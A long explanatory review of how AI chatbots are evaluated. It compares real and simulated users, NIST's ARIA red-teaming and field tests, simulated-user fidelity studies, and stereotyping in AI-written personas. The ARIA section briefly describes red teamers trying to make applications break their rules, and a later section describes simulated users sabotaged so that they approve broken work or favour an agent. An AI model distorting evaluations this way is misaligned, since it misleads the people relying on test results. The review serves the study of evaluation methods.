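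The 34.5% figure does not measure the success rate of today's chatbots. A newer model could fix part of the problem by asking whether a headache came on suddenly, and could make the user's choice easier by suggesting fewer wrong conditions. The team has published its cases, data and code, so others can test whether newer models do either with ordinary users.

### Different people prefer different models

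Bean's team used its sample mainly to estimate one result for the whole country. A larger sample can also show how groups differ. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, in which 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models. All three authors work for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in showing that AI companies need carefully recruited participants. One of Bean's co-authors also acknowledges support from Prolific.

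Each HUMAINE participant chose a topic and wrote messages that went to two unnamed models at once. After at least three turns, the participant picked the better model or declared a tie, both overall and on four qualities. Prolific recruited similar numbers from 22 strata based on age, ethnicity and politics within each country. A participant could belong to several strata, such as Hispanic Americans, Democrats and 18- to 34-year-olds.

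To separate these influences, Petrova and colleagues used a statistical model of each choice. Let η be model A's advantage over model B for a particular person. It consists of the difference in the two models' general popularity plus adjustments for the person's age group, ethnic group and political affiliation. Then

P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

where ν reflects how readily people declare ties. If ν is 0.2 and the models are equally popular with this kind of person, each wins 45% of the time and 9% of comparisons are ties. If η rises to 0.5, A wins 67% and B wins 25%. After estimating the adjustments, the researchers weighted them by each group's share in census data to produce one ranking for the population.

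Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. But the ranking depended on age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among those aged 55 or over, it came fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain.

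Some of this movement is noise, since many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. But noise alone probably doesn't explain why age mattered more, because the strata were similar in size, so chance should have affected all three traits about equally. A ranking based on mostly young volunteers could therefore mislead a company whose customers are older.

HUMAINE was much less informative about safety. Ties made up only 10% of the overall judgements but 65% of those on "trust, ethics and safety". Petrova and colleagues consider two explanations, that the models were about equally safe or that the conversations gave people little to judge, and recommend specially designed scenarios for such qualities. Participants could talk about anything and mostly chose ordinary topics. Over 70% of the conversations were requests for information, and the most common subjects after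 health were sport, technology and cooking.

Preferences are also an imperfect measure of harm. People may well prefer a warm, confident answer that is wrong to a correct one, and nobody in HUMAINE had to act on the answers they got.

### Red teamers and ordinary users on the same systems

In a small pilot, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compared ordinary use of AI applications with deliberate attacks on them. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications. Each application performed one or more of three tasks: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals around dietary needs, and planning trips.

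NIST tested the applications in three ways. In model testing, an engineer ran a fixed list of prompts. Red teamers tried to make the applications break their rules, for example by getting a recipe with a forbidden ingredient. In field testing, people used an application until they had the information they wanted. Seven annotators examined the conversations, and the red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires.

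NIST converted the answers into scores from 0 to 10, with higher scores indicating more risk. NIST (2025) gives these examples:

| | Trip planner | TV application | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Overall score, red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Overall score, field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Broken rules only, red teaming | 3.87 | 5.40 | 4.24 |
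| Broken rules only, field testing | 3.42 | 3.26 | 2.50 |

Each of the three applications got its highest overall score from a different kind of test. The overall scores combine broken rules with complaints such as unhelpful or incomplete answers, and the TV application scored higher in field testing than in red teaming because the field testers were dissatisfied. On broken rules alone, red teaming produced higher scores than field testing for all three applications, as one would expect when people are trying to break them.

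The meal planner did far worse on the fixed prompts than with people. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) offers several possible reasons: users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the model may handle scripted prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble real meal planning. Annotators rated the field testers' conversations with the meal planner as riskier than the testers did (3.56 against 2.03). This fits the first explanation, although the two groups answered different questions.

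All these differences could be due to chance. The published scores are based on 196 conversations, with questionnaires from 19 field testers and 51 red teamers, and have no margins of error. Greenberg and colleagues warn against using them to rank models. The participants also weren't a representative sample of Americans. Any adult living in the United States could enrol as a red teamer, and 457 did (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*).

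NIST originally aimed to test on a larger scale. Its overview of the programme describes field testing with a large number of interactions, which could show how often a system affects people and which people it affects. Nineteen testers are too few to show this. NIST has continued with the approach and published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations in September 2026.

### Acting ill and being ill

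Bean's participants did not have the illnesses they described. The researchers used invented cases to limit the risk to participants, and acknowledge that this removed the urgency and stress of real symptoms. This could have raised or lowered accuracy. A frightened patient may describe symptoms badly, but may also take more care over the decision than someone earning £2.25 for a study. A participant knows only what the text says and cannot check, as a real patient could, whether bending the neck hurts, but the text lists symptoms that a real patient might never think to mention.

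The study also recorded what people said they would do rather than what they did, which is a common weakness. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of research on health chatbots, found that evidence about self-diagnosis and trust in chatbots' advice was based largely on people's intentions.

Studies of real patients don't ask participants to act out scenarios, but they are usually small and hard to generalise from. *More than Decision Support* (2026) followed 25 people with active health problems, 21 of them women, for four weeks as they used chatbots and visited doctors. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a single-hospital study, funded by Google's parent company, in which doctors watched every conversation. They never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance,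 though they corrected or added to as many as six. With only 98 conversations, the true rate of such stops could still be about 3%, and the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether patients were better off.

Online panels leave some people out altogether. Bean's study required participants to be English-speaking adults, and people without internet access could not join. HUMAINE covered two countries and did not stratify by education or income. Weighting can't correct for a missing group, because there are no results from that group to weight. Neither study included 13-year-olds, the age CCDH's researchers posed as.

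People in acute crisis are rarer still. If possible signs of psychosis or mania were as common in a national sample as OpenAI estimates they are among ChatGPT's weekly users, a study the size of Bean's would include about one person with such signs, and one the size of HUMAINE about 16. Even those few might be too unwell to sign up, or might use their conversation to discuss something unrelated.

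## Do language models playing users behave like real users?

Testers who can't recruit people in crisis can have a language model play as many of them as they need. It writes plausible messages but is usually a poor substitute for a real user. In direct comparisons, simulated users tend to be wordier and more polite than people, volunteer more information, and object less when something goes wrong. Systems often score higher with simulated users than with real ones.

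### Three standards of fidelity

A simulated user can *sound* like a real one, writing messages with similar length, tone and typing errors. It can also *act* like one, revealing information, objecting and giving up when a real user would. And the tested system can get *the same score* with simulated users as with real ones. Testers usually care most about the score, but it is much easier to check whether simulated users sound real.

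Researchers usually check whether simulated users sound human with a version of the Turing test, as OpenAI did for its simulated coding tasks. A judge tries to pick out the real conversation, and the closer the judge's accuracy is to 50%, the better the imitation. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) explain why fooling the judge is not enough. Suppose half of real users thank a chatbot for its answer, while the rest complain, change the subject or leave. A simulated user that always says thank you would seem human in every conversation, but the chatbot would never face a complaint. Kang and colleagues also mention a test in which judges took a GPT model for the human 70% of the time. The judges must have been able to tell the two apart to get that far from 50%, even though they usually mislabeled them.

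The three standards can also favour different simulated users. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared six simulated users on 351 real sessions in which people had worked with AI agents on web apps, games and similar projects. One taken from *SimulatorArena* came closest to reproducing a reference ranking of the agents, but another, built from detailed user profiles, behaved most like the real users.

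The team then deliberately gave a simulated user ten faults, such as an instruction to approve broken work, and tested whether four existing sets of fidelity measures detected them. The best two sets detected six of the ten. None of the four detected an instruction to favour one agent, although the instruction changed the agents' scores and ranks. A simulated user can therefore score well on existing fidelity measures and still distort a test's results.

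### 451 people in place of simulated customers

The largest of these comparisons with people uses τ-bench, a test of AI customer service agents. A language model normally plays the customer, and the agent has to change a flight or process a return while following the company's rules. Software then checks whether the agent has left the company's database in the right state.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customers in all 165 tasks, 115 in retail and 50 with an airline, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models, and in 77.8% of conversations with the most favourable one.

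The team summarised each model's fidelity in a User-Sim Index, the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four of these compare behaviour, using simple counts such as the share of messages that contain a polite word. If a count is *M* for the simulated users and *H* for people, its similarity score is

100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, which gives a similarity of about 48. The fifth score measures how closely the agent's success rates with simulated customers match its success rates with people, and the sixth measures how closely the model's ratings of conversations match people's ratings. Because people also differ from one another, the team compared three groups of participants to find how high a score could realistically be.

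| Score | People compared with other people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 |
| Information given | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 |
| Match in success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 |
| Match in ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 |
| **Overall index** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **71.2** |

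DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models, but the index is an average of components whose scores differ widely. GPT-4o sounded very little like the human customers, yet the agent's success rates with it matched those with people almost as closely as the rates from two groups of people matched each other. Among the 16 models in the paper's main table, GPT-4o ranked 13th for style and first for success rates, though several others were within the margin of error.

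The behavioural gaps are easiest to see in the conversations:

- **Communication style.** People wrote messages of three words or fewer 29% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 1% of the time.
- **Information given.** When an agent asked for a name and postcode, one participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, replied in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. The participant needed eight turns to finish the task and GPT-4o needed three.
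- **Clarification.** GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate, even when its instructions were clear.
- **Reaction to errors.** When an agent pulled up the wrong flight booking, a participant repeated "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o apologised and asked the agent to add three bags to a booking that the agent had just said was for a different trip.

Simulated users' excess cooperation and early disclosure probably affect the score most. An agent that forgets to ask for an order number will fail if the customer waits to be asked, but not if the customer gives the number in the first message. An agent that makes a mistake can recover more easily if the customer politely suggests another approach. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". The explanation is plausible, but they did not isolate the cause by making a simulated customer less cooperative and keeping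 everything else the same.

In a small experiment on 50 tasks, the researchers tried to make GPT-5-mini a more realistic user by telling it to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. Its use of polite words fell from 44% to 28% of messages, closer to the human 11%, but its expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%. Overall, the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the average gap between success rates with simulated and real customers grew from 18 to 29 percentage points. Many persona tests rely on such instructions, and this result suggests that they can make a simulated user less like a real one.

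The index is rough because it relies on word lists and patterns. For example, it can count the word "instead" as a change of strategy even if the agent has made no mistake. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues adapted its measures to their own sessions and detected none of the ten sabotaged versions, though the measures may work better in customer service.

The human standard is also imperfect. The participants were paid to act as customers, and GPT-5 screened out conversations it judged to be poorly acted, which may have removed some of the most awkward behaviour. Real customers can also decide that a refund isn't worth the trouble. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that τ-bench's simulated customers cannot decline their goal, and the participants were given the same goals.

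### Right on average, wrong task by task

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first tested how much the choice of simulated user matters. They kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company that changed its simulated user between two tests could mistake a similar gap for an improvement in its agent.

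The team then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks. To choose them, it had run every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and taken three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, from zero successes to five.

To compare the results, the team used calibration error, the average gap between success rates with simulated and real users across the difficulty levels:

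calibration error = Σ *wᵢ* × |*hᵢ* − *sᵢ*|

Here *hᵢ* is the success rate with people at level *i*, *sᵢ* is the same rate with simulated users, and *wᵢ* is the level's share of the human conversations. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent completes 80% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones with simulated users, but 60% and 40% with people. The average is 50% in both cases, but the calibration error is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 percentage points.

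In the study, the agent's success rate with simulated users was 50% by design, because the team had chosen equal numbers of tasks with success rates of 0%, 20% and so on up to 100%. With speakers of Standard American English the rate was 50.6%, but the calibration error for this group was still 11.7 points. Across all the American participants, the agent completed 30.8% of the tasks it had never completed with simulated users, but only 39.0% of those it had completed 60% of the time.

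Part of this error would probably appear even with perfect simulated users. The team seems to have used the same five runs to sort the tasks and to set the simulated success rates. If the agent completes a task 20% of the time, it has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, which would put the task in the 0% group. Five more runs would probably include a success. The sorting therefore exaggerates the simulation's error on the hardest and easiest tasks.

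The simulated rates can't explain the differences between groups of people, because the team compared every group with the same ones. The agent succeeded 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), and the calibration error for them was 20.3 points. The dialect gap in success remained statistically significant after the team adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 or over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though that group included only 22 AAVE speakers.

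The simulated customer had no dialect or background because the team had removed such cues from the instructions. One generic customer can't match two groups with different success rates, and this one's rate was closer to that of the Standard American English speakers. The study doesn't show that dialect itself caused the agent's errors, because all the AAVE speakers identified as Black, all the Standard American English speakers identified as white, and the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, a developer who relied on the simulation would have expected AAVE speakers to do about 10 points better than they did.

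Simulated users also led to different diagnoses of why conversations failed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated users but only 24% of those with people. Most failures with people began with the user, who might misread the instructions or carry out only part of them. Developers who see only simulated conversations may therefore fix the agent's execution errors and neglect its ability to deal with confused users.

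### More persona, less realism

Persona tests give simulated users detailed backgrounds, but neither τ-bench study did. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested whether such backgrounds help. They took about 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and a similar public dataset, covering 16 subjects from computer hardware to mental health. In each conversation, the user had spent at least four turns on a single task. The team summarised each task and had simulated users attempt it with GPT-4o-mini as the chatbot.

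Three general-purpose models played each user twice, once with the persona "a human user" and once with a persona that a language model had written to suit the scenario, such as an adult newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. This made six simulated users. The seventh was UserLM, a model trained on the messages of real chatbot users.

The table shows how much the users wrote and gives two distances between each simulation and real users. One distance compares how often each kind of personal detail occurred, and the other compares how often each kind of feedback occurred. A distance of 0 means a perfect match.

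| User | Words per conversation | Distance in personal details | Distance in feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | – | – |
| UserLM | 90 | 22.7 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic | 418 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, scenario-specific | 524 | 77.7 | 45.3 |
| GPT-5.2, generic | 659 | 58.0 | 27.5 |
| GPT-5.2, scenario-specific | 2,102 | 91.5 | 27.3 |
| Gemma 3, generic | 309 | 57.9 | 27.6 |
| Gemma 3, scenario-specific | 412 | 89.0 | 25.4 |

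Scenario-specific personas made all three models less realistic in what they revealed about themselves. A model given a background tends to recite it, mentioning relatives, past events and plans that a real user would leave out. The personas barely changed the models' feedback, which remained far too positive.

UserLM was closest to real users on most measures, but it wrote less than they did, and both versions of GPT-4o-mini came closer to the number of turns in real conversations. In conversations about job applications, UserLM, unlike real applicants, didn't mention former clients and colleagues. It also had an advantage because its training data came from WildChat, which supplied some of the test conversations.

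Scores that reward a model for expressing its persona as strongly as possible would miss this problem. *EVAL4SIM* (Bao, Perez and colleagues, 2026) instead compares simulated conversations with real ones between people who had been given short character descriptions. A simulation loses points if its personas are harder or easier to recognise than those in the human conversations. None of the ten sets of simulated conversations matched the human ones in all three of trait expression, consistency of style and natural flow. The set with the most human-like consistency came ninth for natural flow.

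These tests concern how much of a persona a model reveals. Whether it portrays the persona's group as a stereotype is a separate problem.

### Training a model to be the user

Most simulated users are chatbots told to act as users. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025), the UserLM paper from Microsoft and Georgia Tech, argues that this role is the opposite of what developers trained the models to do. Developers train assistants to write complete, well-organised answers and go along with what the other person wants, whereas real users make little effort, leave things out and stick to their own aims.

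To train UserLM, the team started with 384,336 English conversations from WildChat, after removing near-duplicates. The procedure had four steps:

1. GPT-4o summarised what the user wanted in each conversation, leaving out the details. If the summary had contained everything, the model could have learned simply to repeat it.
2. The team reversed the usual training task, so that the model had to predict the user's next message from the summary and the conversation so far.
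3. After the assistant's last reply, the model had to produce a special marker that ends the conversation. It could thereby learn when users leave.
4. The team trained the model on about 344,000 of the conversations and kept the others, from different users, for checking and testing.

UserLM started as a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not yet been trained to be a helpful assistant. Starting from an assistant model instead led to worse predictions of what users wrote.

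Some tests show how assistant training makes a model worse at playing a user. In one, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the chatbot replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. A user who wanted to know the answer shouldn't supply it, but GPT-4o tried to in 61% of cases, compared with 20% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini and 6% for UserLM. GPT-4o also abandoned its question more often than GPT-4o-mini when the chatbot suggested another topic, and it almost never ended a conversation at the right point.

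A better assistant may or may not be a better simulated user, so testers have to check. Naous and colleagues say that better assistants make worse simulators, which is a stronger claim than their results support. GPT-4o beat GPT-4o-mini on three of their six measures, including the variety of its opening messages, and lost on the other three. Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models simulated users more faithfully within the GPT family, but not reliably so in other families.

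Kang and colleagues compared base models with the assistants made from them. In a travel-planning exercise, the assistants stated three to seven times as many preferences per message as people or base models did. When the other speaker asked how they were, a person and a base model answered that they were fine. The assistant added that it was in town for the day and wanted outdoor seating because of COVID. Base models sometimes wander off topic, so the team had a base model write several possible messages and an assistant choose between them, which kept most of the variety. The team measured how closely the messages resembled human ones, but not whether a tested system would get the same score as it would with real users.

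GPT-4o scored 74.6% on a set of maths and programming tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, but they didn't test GPT-4o with human users on the same tasks, so its score with real users could be closer to either figure. UserLM also conveyed somewhat less of the required information and often added demands that weren't in the task, which may have caused some of GPT-4o's failures. On τ-bench, where the customer has to follow detailed instructions, UserLM scored only 62.0 on the User-Sim Index and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

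### The case for simulated users

Simulated users can still be good enough to compare systems. For *SimulatorArena*, 107 paid participants worked with nine language models on maths problems and documents, and rated how well each model had helped. GPT-4o then played the users, and a language model did the rating. With basic instructions, the correlation between the simulated and human ratings was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents, where 1 means identical rankings. With detailed user profiles, it rose to 0.77 and 0.70.

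The source of the personas may explain why this result differs from the finding that scenario-specific personas reduce realism. *SimulatorArena* drew each profile from a real person's conversation, whereas a language model invented the scenario-specific personas. In maths, the most useful details were about how the person interacted, such as message length and whether they asked for clarification. Describing how someone talks may therefore improve a persona more than adding biographical detail.

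The improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because the profiles came from the same conversations whose ratings the simulation had to reproduce. Each correlation is also calculated from 27 averages, and it would stay the same if every simulated rating were two points too high. The correlations therefore support using simulated users to rank systems, but not to estimate how often a system fails. The method may improve, since *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that specially trained simulated users predicted the participants' ratings better than prompted ones did.

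Testing with simulated users can be much cheaper than testing with people. In *SimulatorArena*, the human evaluation of nine models cost about $10,000, and the simulated evaluation cost less than 3% as much. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi and Goldman (2026) of Google Research also cite the expense of live testing as a reason to develop better simulated users.

Simulation also lets testers give every system the same user. In *SimulatorArena*, when two people worked on the same kind of document topic with the same model, they rated the interaction differently 78.5% of the time. A new panel might therefore rate an unchanged chatbot differently. A tester can run the same persona before and after an update and be more confident that the update caused any change.

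Simulation also lets researchers run tests that would be unethical with real vulnerable people. A simulated teenager does not have to be typical to show that a failure is possible, as long as a real teenager could plausibly have written the same messages.

### From refunds to distress

Most of this evidence comes from settings far from mental health. Both τ-bench studies used customer service tasks, one in retail and airlines and the other in retail only. The UserLM scores come from maths and programming, and *SimulatorArena* covers maths and documents. Liu and colleagues included 62 real conversations about mental health, but compared how users wrote, not how often the chatbot gave harmful replies. None of these studies shows whether a chatbot fails equally often with simulated and real users in distress.

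The same biases might make a chatbot look safer or more dangerous in such tests than it is. A simulated user that discloses too much may state its symptoms in the first message, and Common Sense Media's testers found that chatbots handled explicit statements better than scattered hints. An overly cooperative one might agree to call a helpline when a real teenager would ignore the suggestion. Both biases would make the chatbot look safer. Instructions to push for a bad answer, like those in SIM-VAIL, could make it look more dangerous.

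Many harms depend on what users do with an AI's advice, as in Bean's medical experiment, where simulated patients greatly outperformed real participants. Wang and Hu (2026) studied one such decision in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* In an earlier experiment, people had read the beginning of an AI's answer, worded with more or less certainty, and chosen whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. Wang and Hu gave language models the same choice.

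For the best of the four models in the main comparison, rates of reliance differed from the human rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Its estimates of how much reliance differed between subjects such as maths and law were off by an average of 8.3 points. Repeating the experiment with new people would be expected to give an error of about 3.5 points on that second measure, and assuming that the subject made no difference would have given 4.6. The models were open and had at most 72 billion parameters, so current frontier models might do better.

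Children are also hard to simulate, because a language model has to write as if it lacked most of its knowledge. Kang and colleagues report that both base models and assistants have difficulty doing this. A simulated 13-year-old may therefore ask about a drug by its correct name, or notice a mistake in the chatbot's answer, when a real child would do neither.

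## Do personas stereotype the people they stand for?

Personas that language models write or play often stereotype the people they stand for. The models tend to make members of a group sound alike, keep returning to the trait that defines the group, and leave out hardship. Basing simulations on long interviews with real people reduces these faults but doesn't eliminate them. Giving up personas also has a drawback, because an average over a representative sample can hide a small group entirely.

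### Four faults

Suppose testers want to know whether a chatbot can help an older person with poor eyesight manage a bank account. They invent Joan, who is 76 and has macular disease, which damages the centre of the retina. Joan can misrepresent older people with poor eyesight in four ways.

A persona such as Joan may have a *false trait*. The testers might assume that she has never banked online, even if most people like her have done so for years. The simulated Joan then asks only beginners' questions, and the chatbot passes. It might fail with a real user who asks why her screen reader, which reads on-screen text aloud, skips the payment button.

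A persona may exaggerate a true trait. Joan does see badly, but she says so in every message. These reminders lead the chatbot to describe everything in words, so the test can miss a failure that real users might meet, such as the chatbot telling someone who never mentions her poor eyesight to click the green button. The reminders might also cause a failure that real users would seldom meet, such as the chatbot repeatedly suggesting that Joan ask a relative for help.

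The testers may also *flatten* the group by making its members too alike. Suppose they generate fifty versions of Joan, and all fifty enlarge the text on their screens. A chatbot whose tables don't work with a screen reader would pass all fifty tests but fail every screen-reader user. If the tables break only when enlarged, the chatbot would fail all fifty tests, although many real users would have no trouble.

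Finally, Joan may be an *outsider's portrait*, the person sighted people imagine. She is frightened of scams and grateful for any help. A chatbot that talks down to her passes the test because she never objects, but a real user might close the window. Testers who think she needs protecting may also fail a chatbot for giving the detailed answer a real user would want.

When GPT-4 gave views on immigration while playing a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". This reply both exaggerates the disability and is probably closer to what a sighted person would imagine than to what a blind person would say.

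### Groups as outsiders see them

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) is the most direct test of whether models portray a group as outsiders imagine it. Wang and her colleagues recruited 3,200 people in the United States for studies of 16 identities. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four language models then answered as members of each group, giving 100 answers per question.

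One question asked what it is like to belong to the group in America today. The team compared the answers using six measures of similarity for each of four models, making 24 comparisons per group. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of the 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. On political questions, this was true in 27 of 48 comparisons for people with impaired vision but only 15 of 48 for White people. The pattern disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive or to reword it positively.

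All six measures use the same answers, so 18 of 24 is much weaker evidence than 18 separate experiments would be. Still, the explanation is plausible. People rarely state their identity when they write online, so text that mentions a blind person may well come from someone who can see. White people seldom mention their own race, which could explain why the models also portrayed them as outsiders would. Wang and colleagues expect the problem to persist in newer models trained in the same way, but the models they tested date from 2023.

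More recent models still produce some familiar stereotypes of old age. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (Sojib, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 594 stories that Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 wrote about everyday subjects such as online banking. Younger characters helped the protagonist in about 55% of the stories about older adults, while people of the protagonist's own age helped in 8%. In one story, a daughter decides to renovate her father's home and tells him it is for his safety. Researchers call this benevolent ageism, which combines warmth with an assumption that the older person is less capable.

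The stories didn't portray older people as helpless. Older protagonists solved the main problem themselves in 46% of stories and younger ones in 57%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sojib and colleagues also had no data on how often real older people get such help, so the 55% may not be an exaggeration.

### Measuring caricature

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) proposed a way to measure exaggeration. It defines a simulation as a caricature if its answers can be distinguished from those the model gives as an unspecified "person" and they exaggerate the persona's defining characteristics at the expense of the topic.

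To measure exaggeration, they place texts on a scale that runs from words typical of the topic to words typical of the persona. The score is

exaggeration = (*a* − *b*) / (*c* − *b*)

where *a* is the position of the persona's answers on the topic, *b* is the position of an unspecified person's answers on the topic, and *c* is the position of the persona's answers when there is no topic. Suppose the topic is gardening, and the positions are 0.4 for Joan, 0.1 for an unspecified person and 0.5 for Joan talking about nothing in particular. The score is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, so Joan's remarks on gardening are three-quarters of the way to being remarks about Joan.

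GPT-4 was most likely to produce caricatures when simulating political groups or marginalised racial and ethnic groups, and when the topic was general and uncontroversial. One simulated non-binary person, when asked about computers and electronics, talked about identity. This is a problem for tests of everyday use, since real users with a disability presumably ask about recipes and broken printers like everyone else.

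The score compares a model only with itself, so it can't show whether real people would have said the same. A persona with a false trait could still get a low score.

In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) looked for caricature by having five open models write self-descriptions as members of 15 groups that combined gender with race or ethnicity. They then counted the words that were significantly more common for each group than for White or male personas. Non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas had the most such words and the least varied descriptions. The typical words for Hispanic men included "salsa", and those for Asian men included "martial". Not all of the distinctive words are stereotypes, but many appear to be.

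### Many personas, one person

Flattening appears in almost every study that looks for it. In the experiment by Wang's team, nearly every model gave less varied answers than people did, for every group and on almost every measure. The two GPT models typically used only three of five possible answers in 100 attempts. When playing non-binary people, the models often wrote complaints that others ignored their pronouns, as if all non-binary people used "they". Real participants pointed out that some use "he" as well. Wang and colleagues blame training that rewards a model for producing the most likely text, which makes it less likely to represent unusual members of a group. The flattening was cruder in the stories about ageing, where Gemini named 64 of its 66 older protagonists Arthur.

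Personas can also hide differences between groups. In *Telling Is Not Seeing*, Chen (2026) gave Gemini, Claude and GPT models personas based on real people whose answers were on record. In one study, all 19 deaf or hard-of-hearing viewers preferred two-line subtitles to three-line ones, compared with 14 of 27 hearing English speakers. Every persona preferred two lines, and so did the models without a persona. The personas therefore matched the deaf viewers by coincidence and were wrong about nearly half of the hearing ones. The human groups differed clearly on seven of the comparisons Chen considered fair, and the personas reproduced none of these differences.

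### Sight too good and lives too pleasant

Chen also tested whether a model can play someone like Joan. The personas described 56 real people with low vision, giving each person's eye-chart score, contrast sensitivity and diagnosis. The models took a reading test with smaller and smaller print. Gemini stopped within one chart line of the stated score for 50 of the 56 personas. Stopping that close to the score is wrong for many people with macular disease, who can identify single letters but can't read sentences of the same size. For this group, the personas of all three frontier models read smaller print than the real people could.

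In another test, Chen told 14 models that their vision was 20/940. People with vision that poor can only guess at the objects in a photograph, but the models still named 84% to 98% of the objects correctly. A simulated Joan would therefore have no trouble with a chart that a real user couldn't see, and the chatbot would pass the test. The personas were short, however, and fuller descriptions might work better.

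But adding detail can also introduce false traits. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used six open models to generate about a million personas. They started with census facts such as age, sex, race and state, then had the models add more and more detail about each person's life and opinions. In one simulation of the 2024 US presidential election using the most detailed personas, the Democrats won every state. Personas made only of census facts came closest to the real result.

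The personas became more cheerful as the models wrote more. The descriptions that Li and colleagues examined often included "proud" and "community" but had no words about hardship. The researchers did not compare them with real people's descriptions of themselves, and real people may also prefer to mention what they're proud of.

Specialists regard such over-sanitised portraits as one of the worst problems with AI-generated personas. In *Generative AI personas considered harmful*, Amin, Salminen and colleagues asked 17 persona experts to rate 20 problems from 1 to 7. Over-sanitisation averaged 5.82, second to made-up details at 5.94, though the order of the two means little with so few experts. The paper also describes an earlier study in which GPT-4 wrote 450 personas of people with addictions. The personas made substance abuse seem less serious than it is, and some confused the symptoms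 and treatment of opioid addiction with those of addiction to benzodiazepines (sedatives).

Over-sanitisation may be the most harmful of these errors in a safety test. A persona whose addiction is under control has no reason to ask how to mix drugs, so the test never checks whether the chatbot would respond safely.

Many persona makers would not notice if their personas stereotyped people. *Creating and Evaluating Personas Using Generative AI* (Amin, Salminen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 articles and found that 45% did not evaluate their personas. In some of the others, the same model wrote and judged the personas.

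### Do interviews help?

The best evidence for a remedy comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer spoke for about two hours with each of 1,052 American adults, who also filled in surveys. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 used different kinds of information to predict each person's answers to other survey questions.

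| What the model knew about the person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| *The person's own answers two weeks later* | *79.5%* |

Giving everyone the sample's most common answer would have scored 59.3%, so demographic facts added almost nothing to accuracy. Short self-descriptions did no better, and the model seems to have used stereotypes to supply what they left out. Simulations based on these descriptions agreed more with a prediction from the person's demographics than with the person, by 15.6 percentage points. Simulations based on both interviews and surveys agreed slightly more with the person.

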